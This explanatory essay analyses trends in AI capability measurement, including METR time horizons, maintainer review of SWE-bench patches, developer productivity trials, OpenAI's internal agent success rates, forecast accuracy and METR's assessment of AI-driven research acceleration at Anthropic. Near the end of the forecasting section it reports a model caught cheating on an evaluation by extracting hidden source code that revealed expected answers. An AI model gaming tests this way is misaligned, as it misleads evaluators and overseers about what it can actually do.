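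Even when a passing solution was not ready to merge, the model had done much of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to make such a solution acceptable, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

In March 2026 METR published a larger test, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems, and a PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used that figure to correct for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. Even after the correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the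 benchmark's tests.

The maintainers' verdicts also improved more slowly from model to model than the test scores did, though METR considers this finding less certain. If the finding is right, automatic scoring overstates how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are. However, each model had only one chance, whereas a human developer would get the maintainer's comments and try again.

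How much this matters to a lawmaker depends on the danger in question. A tester's automatic score is closer to the ability that matters for hacking than for commercial software, because an attacker's code only has to work once, while a software company's staff must be able to maintain its code for years.

### Do developers work faster with AI?

One way to avoid the scoring problem is to give people AI tools and measure how long their own work takes. METR did this in early 2025 for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

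The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The result is about models that are now very old, and it doesn't show how useful AI is today. It is still a good example of why a longer time horizon may not bring a practical benefit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, measured against contractors who were new to the code. The developers in this study knew their code extremely well, and their projects had many unwritten standards. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting the rest.

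In a follow-up begun later in 2025, METR estimated that AI now cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, since the follow-up probably understated the effect. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on a single task a less meaningful measure.

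METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking for alternatives, such as analysing records of what agents do. The direction of the bias is clear but its size is unknown, so there is no clean experimental estimate of how much current models speed up programming.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

The best direct evidence on real work now comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every working day of human labour.

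OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the last six months of data, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

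This rise can be turned into a rough doubling time. In METR's formula, the natural logarithm of the odds of success rises by β each time the horizon doubles. The logarithm is −1.21 for 23% and −0.16 for 46%. With GPT-5's β of 0.56, the number of doublings is

(−0.16 + 1.21) / 0.56 ≈ 1.9

over seven months, or one every 3.7 months. METR's latest figure is 3.6. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody has published β for OpenAI's tasks. If success fell off twice as steeply with length, the doubling time would be 7.5 months. Even so, the data give no sign that agents improved only on benchmarks while real work stood still.

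The length of the horizon differs, however. If a task in this group typically takes 2.8 hours, a 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours. METR's figure for the best public models in November was about 40 hours, 17 times as long.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If the tasks were similar in length, the same formula would give a horizon about 20 times as long for the checks as for the inference code. The gap between two kinds of work at one company could therefore be as large as the gap between METR's suite and OpenAI's average.

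An agent with a 46% success rate saves time only if giving it instructions and checking the result are quick enough. Suppose a researcher hands over a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes on instructions and checking, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. The expected time is 20 minutes plus 54% of 180, or just under two hours, so the researcher saves about an hour. If instructions and checking take more than 83 minutes (46% of 180), the researcher would do better to work alone. This is one way capable models could have slowed developers down in 2025. When instructions and checking are quick, a researcher might happily run many agents that fail half the time. Udinmwen reports spending of up to $23,000 a day.

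### How the choice of tasks affects the figure

Researchers at OpenAI choose which tasks to delegate, and they pick ones they expect an agent to manage. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what agents wrote. Agents' success rate across all of the researchers' work would presumably be lower than their rate on the delegated tasks.

The same freedom can hide progress over time. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and three-quarters of the delegated tasks are routine. The overall success rate is 50%. A better model then succeeds at 70% of routine tasks and 30% of hard ones. If researchers respond by delegating as many hard tasks as routine ones, the overall rate stays at 50%. OpenAI found that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect,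 but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

Other changes raise the rate without any improvement in the models. Researchers may learn to write clearer instructions, or learn which tasks to do themselves. OpenAI's classifier also leaves out tasks whose outcome it can't determine, and these probably include much of the vague, open-ended work that agents do worst. The rise from 23% to 46% therefore measures how well people and agents work together on the tasks people choose, which is more relevant to the economy than a benchmark score but harder to extrapolate.

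In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still fail more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when working alone, because human direction includes stepping in when the agent goes wrong.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

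The writer Ramez Naam made the most forceful case from these data, three days after OpenAI published them. Naam took horizons at 80% success from OpenAI's and Google's reports on work inside the companies, including the published description of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and compared them with METR horizons converted from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

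Naam blames benchmark designers' preference for tasks that a computer can grade. These tasks leave out the messier parts of real work, even within computer science. Naam does not accuse METR of hiding this limitation, and credits it with trying to build better tests.

The internal horizons work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, based on another of Naam's comparisons. A reconstruction puts the best models' horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's.

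Based on OpenAI's figures, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes looks low but possible. A 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and GPT-5's β would give an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. For the 80% horizon to be 12 minutes, the success rate would have to fall more gradually as tasks get longer, with agents failing quite often even at short tasks.

METR's November result supports the 33-fold ratio much better than the 133-fold one. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore imply an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, which is 33 to 50 times 12 minutes. The reconstructed 26.7 hours is about three times too long by this standard. In an addendum, Naam answers the objection that the ECI may not be the right measure. That objection looks correct for the 133-fold ratio, but it does not undermine the 33-fold one.

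Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best models can do at work. Naam points out that Anthropic has not published comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot use Anthropic's data to refute Naam or to confirm the same gap at Anthropic. Even a lead for Anthropic would not explain a ratio that compares the results of OpenAI's models at work with the same models' benchmark scores.

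The most serious objection Naam lists is the one about impossible tasks. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, and people have completed most of the tasks in its original suite. Researchers' everyday requests aren't filtered this way, so they may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or implement an idea that can't work. An agent will fail these tasks however capable it is, and the effect is larger when the success threshold is high.

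Suppose agents succeed at 46% of tasks that take 2.8 hours, that β is 0.56 for the tasks that can be done, and that some fixed share of tasks of every length is impossible:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success needed on the others to reach 80% overall | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 25 minutes |
| 10% | 89% | 14 minutes |
| 15% | 94% | 7 minutes |
| 20% | 100% | None |

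If one task in ten were impossible, the expected 25 minutes would fall almost to Naam's 12. But even 25 minutes is only a sixteenth of 6.7 hours, the bottom of the range for METR's tasks. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of about two in the 33-fold ratio between 6.7 hours and 12 minutes, leaving a real difference of more than tenfold between benchmark tasks and delegated work.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. A growing gap would matter more for forecasts than the gap itself, but the evidence for it is weaker. At METR's latest pace, the horizon would have slightly more than doubled in those four months. In the table, raising the share of impossible tasks from 10% to 15% is enough to halve the measured horizon. If researchers began trying slightly more ambitious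 tasks over the summer, that could have hidden the whole improvement. The unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is much less sensitive to such a change, and it doubled between March and October.

### From a gap to a delay

A constant gap puts off the date at which AI reaches any given level in real work, but does not change the doubling time. The delay is

delay = d × log₂(G)

where d is the doubling time and G is the size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months each. Google's 41-fold gap gives 19 months, and the 17-fold gap at 50% success gives 15. Even a large dispute about the size of the gap therefore moves the date by only a few months. A slower trend makes the same gap more costly: with a doubling time of seven months, 33-fold means almost three years.

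A widening gap has a different effect. If the benchmark horizon doubles every d months and the gap doubles every g months, the doubling time r of the horizon in real work follows from

1/r = 1/d − 1/g

An 80% time horizon of 12 minutes would have to grow 200-fold, or double 7.6 times, to reach 40 hours, a working week.

| Gap between benchmarks and work | Doubling time in real work | Time from 12 minutes to 40 hours |
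|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3.6 months | 2.3 years |
| Doubles every year | 5.1 months | 3.3 years |
| Doubles every six months | 9.0 months | 5.7 years |

If the gap doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon in real work would not grow at all, however steep METR's chart looked.

Naam's 33-fold ratio is therefore a much weaker objection to early rules than it sounds. If the METR trend holds and the gap stays constant, the same developments would arrive a year and a half later. A widening gap would change the argument much more, but the evidence for one is four months of data at the success level that a few impossible tasks can most easily distort.

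The time horizon in office work is the natural measure for predicting job losses, but it isn't the right one for every rule. The benchmark horizon may give better warning of misuse. An official who treats every danger as 18 months further off because researchers' agents often fail at work would be making the opposite mistake, underestimating how urgent some dangers are.

### Work that depends on judgement

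Agents may also lack abilities that success rates on delegated tasks hardly measure, such as deciding which research questions are worth asking. It can take months to find out whether such a decision was good, so reinforcement learning gets no quick signal of success.

In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested this sort of judgement by having models design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's staff found none of the proposals useful, so either the bar must be low or "borderline" must mean very little. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

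Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor said researchers need to do much more work to fully understand these abilities. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects it will remain hard to establish trends on tasks without a clear right answer.

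The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, but two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time or to predict whether the next step will take three months or three years. A few experts scoring proposals also produce far less data than a program scoring thousands of runs, and the experts may disagree. Lawmakers writing a rule about AI that can direct its own research would have to rely on judgements like these for the ability that matters most, and they could learn little from METR's 3.6-month doubling time about how long they had.

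## Can the trend be extended into the future?

Measurements cover only existing models, so to predict what models will be able to do in three years, a forecaster has to choose a curve, fit it to past results and extend it. David Rein, a METR researcher interviewed in September 2025 for episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, called the exponential trend extremely robust but said there were big questions about how well it would continue.

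### Which curve?

METR fits an exponential because it described past models much better than the alternatives METR tried. METR compared three curves on models released between early 2019 and March 2025: an exponential, a straight line on an ordinary chart, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. In the simplest hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The comparison is good evidence against growth that fast, but weaker evidence against a gentler acceleration.

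An S-shaped curve rises exponentially at first and then levels off below a ceiling. METR doesn't fit one because horizon growth has shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. In the standard version, the doubling time at a horizon h is

d / (1 − h/K)

where K is the ceiling and d is the doubling time far below it. With d at 3.6 months and the horizon at 40 hours, different ceilings give:

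| Ceiling | Share of the ceiling reached at 40 hours | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.6 months |
| 4,000 hours | 1% | 3.6 months |
| 400 hours | 10% | 4.0 months |
| 160 hours | 25% | 4.8 months |
| 80 hours | 50% | 7.2 months |

Kinniment and colleagues' interval for the doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, covers every row but the last. Their result is evidence against a ceiling of 80 hours, but it doesn't distinguish a ceiling of 160 hours, about a month of work, from no ceiling. METR warns that small differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings.

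A piecewise curve has straight stretches with different slopes. The TH1.1 results suggest a bend around 2024, and METR noted that its single line from 2019 fitted them slightly less well than it had fitted the TH1 results. But a forecaster has to choose the date of the bend, and with so few frontier models a year, many dates fit. Part of the bend may also come from the scale, because in 2024 and early 2025 the best models were mostly moving through the part below 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy. A piecewise fit gives no reason to expect the latest slope to last, since the line has already bent once.

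### From a working week to a working year

The choice of curve matters more the further ahead one looks. Going from a 40-hour horizon to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes log₂(2,000/40), or 5.64, doublings. At a constant pace, the time needed is 5.64 times the doubling time. If each doubling takes a fraction q of the time of the last, and the next one takes d, then n doublings take

d × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

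If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 5.64 doublings take 16 months.

| Assumption | Time from 40 to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 39 months | Early 2030 |
| Every 3.6 months for a year, then every seven | 28 months | March 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours | 24 months | November 2028 |
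| Doubling every 3.6 months | 20 months | July 2028 |
| Next doubling in 3.6 months, each later one 10% shorter | 16 months | March 2028 |

With a ceiling below 2,000 hours, the horizon would never get there.

Accelerating growth would reach this target only four months sooner than a steady doubling time of 3.6 months, while a return to the old seven-month doubling time would delay it by 19 months. These gaps depend on the trend's future path, which better measurement of existing models won't settle. ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which shifts the date for this target by about two months.

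The gap between the steady and accelerating projections widens later. Another 50-fold rise, to 100,000 hours, would take 20 more months at the steady pace but only nine if doubling times keep shrinking. Under the accelerating formula, any number of doublings would take at most d/(1 − q), which is 36 months here, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029.

### Do the doublings get shorter?

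One version of the *AI 2027* timelines model, published in April 2025, used this 10% rule. The model estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. It gave faster-than-exponential growth a weight of 45%. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the weight should have been higher.

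Their main argument depends on how time horizons are defined. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. So if such an AI can be built with a finite amount of computing and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

I think this is right as far as it goes – the trouble is the words "at some point".

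The argument doesn't establish when growth would become faster than exponential. Growth could stay exponential up to 10,000 hours, in which case the later speedup would not affect the 2,000-hour example.

The forecasters' other argument does apply to the near future. They reason that doubling task length from one minute to two may require new skills, but doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires more of the same planning, progress tracking and recovery from mistakes. A model that can do these things on one very long task should be able to do them on another. Cotra's point about dividing long projects into shorter ones leads to a similar conclusion.

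The forecasters quote *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, in which the blogger titotal, a physicist, says that a model should have either a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and finds that this one has neither. Many different curves fit the past horizons but predict very different futures. When titotal ran the model backwards, it also matched earlier horizons poorly.

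The forecasters blamed much of the poor match on a programming error. Correcting the errors that titotal and another critic found, along with a few smaller changes, moved one forecaster's median date for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. Its chance of arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. After the correction, the accelerating curve matched past horizons better and the exponential matched them worse, but the forecasters admit they were lucky, because they had not checked this before publishing.

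Fixing errors shifted the model's dates by two years, which is a good reason not to rely on them. It is only a weak reason to reject acceleration, which has to be judged on the horizons themselves. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on TH1.1 doubled about every 3.7 months. From Opus 4.5 to METR's November 2026 result, it doubled about every 4.1 months. Under the 10% rule, the later doublings should have been clearly faster. The difference is small, the task suite changed in between, and the interval for Opus 4.5 is wide enough to reverse it. Still, the late-2026 data provide no evidence that doubling times are shrinking.

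### What drives the trend

A trend can stay steady while its causes change greatly. Companies lengthen horizons by training models with more computing power, finding better algorithms, using more reinforcement learning, and letting models do more computing on each task.

Before 2024, the computing power used to train frontier models grew three- to fourfold a year. Horizons grew about as fast, doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Then horizons began growing roughly tenfold a year without a matching increase in the growth of compute, so something else must have caused the acceleration.

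The leading candidate is reinforcement learning, which companies began to scale up with the reasoning models of 2024. Many forecasters regard this as a one-time gain. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase that share 50-fold before it reaches half. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute. Horizon growth would then slow towards its old pace, though the earlier gains would remain. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum page that introduces a series of essays by Toby Ord, reports Ord's finding that reinforcement learning yields much less from extra compute than earlier stages of training do.

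In November 2025, a single model release cut the estimated doubling time since o3 from eight months to about four and a half. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a TH1 horizon of 173 minutes, up from 94 for o3 seven months earlier, and progress seemed to have slowed. Days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 289 minutes.

Growth also did not return to the old pace over the following year. The horizon rose from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on TH1.1 to more than twice what the long-run trend predicted. But a more recent slowdown could easily have gone unnoticed. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months until May and every seven months afterwards, it would have reached 31 hours, which METR could hardly distinguish from 40 hours.

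AI's growing contribution to research could also hide a decline in the gains from reinforcement learning. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier, as with reinforcement learning, and much of the rest to AI doing research work.

### When compute growth slows

The argument that compute growth must slow is mostly about money. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on training compute in one year and wants 3.5 times as much compute every year. After four years it needs 150 times as much. Even if the price of computing falls by 30% a year, that year's compute would cost $360 billion. Few companies could pay that, and none could keep multiplying it for long. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build.

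The effect of a compute slowdown on horizons depends on how much of the growth comes from compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same compute. Suppose compute grows 3.5-fold a year and better algorithms multiply that gain by three, for a combined growth of 10.5-fold. Algorithms then supply about 47% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a doubling time of 3.6 months would therefore lengthen to 7.7 months.

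That may be too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Davidson adds that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case a halt in compute growth would also slow the search for better methods. Companies were still adding compute in late 2026, so METR's results do not yet show how a halt would affect progress. They do show that compute growth alone cannot explain the recent pace.

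### The rising cost of running agents

A longer horizon may also reflect a larger budget. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the text they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency also improved enormously, so the net effect on cost is not obvious. If costs rise faster than horizons, METR's chart would increasingly show what is possible at any price, which Ord compares to Formula 1 racing.

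Ord measures a model's hourly cost, which is the cost of running it on a task as long as its 50% horizon, divided by the task's length in human hours. Ord read these costs off a chart METR had published of the horizon each model reached at different spending limits.

| | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost near the limit of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
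| o3 | $40 | $350 |

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. Ord acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated prices for OpenAI's newest models from the price of o1, an expensive older model.

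A bigger problem with dividing a spending limit by a horizon is that the limit applies to every task in the suite, including tasks much longer than the horizon. Solving those longer tasks raises a model's fitted horizon, so the limit has to cover the price of a four-hour task even if the horizon comes out below two hours. Typical runs cost far less; the median cost of GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29.

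A more direct check, proposed by a reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, is whether running costs double faster than horizons do. In METR's run data, they don't appear to. Successful runs on tasks near each model's 50% horizon have cost a small fraction of what a human would be paid for the same work, recently about 3%, with no upward trend. Horizons still double about every three months when only successes that cost less than 1/32 of human pay are counted.

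Ord's worry could still come true for later models, since these figures predate TH2. But if the cost of a task at the horizon doubled every three months and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the hourly cost would double only every 18 months. It would take about seven and a half years to rise from 3% of human pay to 100%.

### How past forecasts turned out

Some forecasts that extend METR's trend line are now old enough to check against results. Their errors are easiest to compare when measured in doublings.

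| Forecast or scenario | 50% horizon expected | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for November 2026 | 8 hours | About 40 hours | 2.3 doublings too low |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario, for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.8 doublings too high |
| Cotra in January 2026, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours in November | 0.7 doublings too low |
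| Cotra in March 2026, for the end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours in November | At least 1.3 doublings too high |

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had seen reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning would drive very fast progress in 2025. An eight-hour horizon by August was an example of what that might look like, not a firm prediction. When GPT-5 fell well short, Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt wrote that Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and Opus 4.6 then performed significantly above expectations. AI reached the eight-hour horizon about half a year later than in the fast scenario.

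Cotra based January's median forecast on the long-run trend, which pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but raised it to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real. Cotra soon abandoned that figure as too low and replaced it with a higher guess in March. Compared with the November result, and assuming 3.6 months per doubling, the January forecast was off by less than three months of progress and the March guess by nearly five. The comparison is a little unfair to the March guess, which was about tasks like those in TH1.1, while the November result came from TH2.

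Models improved more slowly than *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve projected. According to a reader in tdo's thread, the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes that August, and even the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, released in November, was only 4 hours 49 minutes on the suite then in use. Another reader noted that the scenario projected a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%. If the 80% horizon in November 2026 was 7 to 10 hours, as its usual ratio to the 50% horizon implies, models passed four hours that summer, six to eight months later than the curve projected.

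Naam complains that influential forecasts predict AI will do tasks that take people years as early as 2027. To reach even 2,000 hours, about one working year, by the end of 2027, the horizon would have to double every 2.4 months. That rate is near the fast end of METR's interval, so it is possible but a poor central forecast.

Forecasts will get harder to score because measured time horizons depend more and more on how testers treat cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on which runs METR counted as cheating and how it scored them, so two forecasters with very different numbers could both have claimed to be right.

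## Could AI that does AI research make the trend faster?

The trend can also speed up if AI models take over part of the research that produces the next models. Better models would then make research faster, and faster research would produce better models sooner. AI researchers usually call this loop recursive self-improvement. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion" driven by this loop to the mathematician I. J. Good.

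AI could also give progress a one-time boost. If models make researchers twice as fast and never become more useful than that, the doubling time falls and then stays constant. It keeps falling only if each generation of models speeds up research further.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free computing. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer.

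*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes models the company never released, dated to the day when most employees could use them. METR found that since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well.

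The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

METR's time horizons provide a rough check. If their growth had sped up as much as the index, the 131-day doubling time of the TH1.1 trend from 2023 would have halved, and the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 would have grown to about 250 hours a year later. The best public models reached about 40 hours, almost exactly what growth at the old pace would have given. A speed-up of 1.4 times would have given 80 hours, and the two measurements are too uncertain to rule that out.

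Public models therefore show at most a modest acceleration in 2026. METR could still be right about Anthropic. The company's unreleased models may be well ahead, or it may have sped up mostly by catching up with the rest of the field. But the Anthropic assessment doesn't justify halving METR's 3.6-month doubling time.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

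METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers reported "signs of life". For now, the acceleration comes mainly from people working with AI.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because the redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had access to that evidence and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

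METR disclosed further reasons for caution. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

### One larger model, or a steeper trend?

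Some of the apparent acceleration may come from a single model. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, and a larger model can cause a one-time jump in scores without changing the pace of research. A straight line fitted across that jump would be steeper than the trend on either side of it.

Results from unreleased models rule out the possibility that scores jumped at Mythos Preview and otherwise rose at the old rate. With public models alone, someone could still argue this, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Adding the newest of the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

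A mixture of the two still fits. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, and finds the new slope is 1.63 times the old one. The ratio is 1.69 if the faster pace starts ten weeks after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview, to give them time to make use of it.

The main argument for a jump is that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7. If better algorithms explained Mythos Preview's lead, Opus 4.7 should have benefited from them too, unless Anthropic trained it with unusually little compute. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice that rate. The error bars are wide enough for noise to explain some of the pattern.

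These readings give fairly similar dates. Progress that would have taken three years at the old pace takes 19 months at 1.9 times that pace and 22 months at 1.63 times, and the jump would make up some of that three-month difference. A jump with no change in slope would be much less alarming, because it would bring every later date forward by the same amount.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

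Anthropic had already written a capability threshold for this kind of speed-up into its Responsible Scaling Policy. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

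According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up from AI was less than twofold. Anthropic was less certain in a private version of its risk report, where its central estimate was just below twofold. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

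By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

Whether Cotra is right depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly during METR's baseline period, twice that pace could still fall short of the threshold. A threshold of exactly two is also hard to apply when reasonable estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. It is even harder because the company that must apply it controls most of the evidence.

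While METR was still working, Dario Amodei publicly urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the same time.

### Cotra's estimate of the extra research labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one of the inputs.

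The other main input is training compute, which multiplies the gains from better algorithms, or software progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth, so

m = 1 + (A − 1)/s

- A is the speed-up in overall progress.
- s is the share of normal progress that comes from software.
- m is the speed-up needed in software progress.

For a doubling (A = 2), m is 3 if software normally supplies half of all progress and 2.5 if it supplies two-thirds. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

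The next step is from software progress to labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs:

m = L^a × E^(1 − a)

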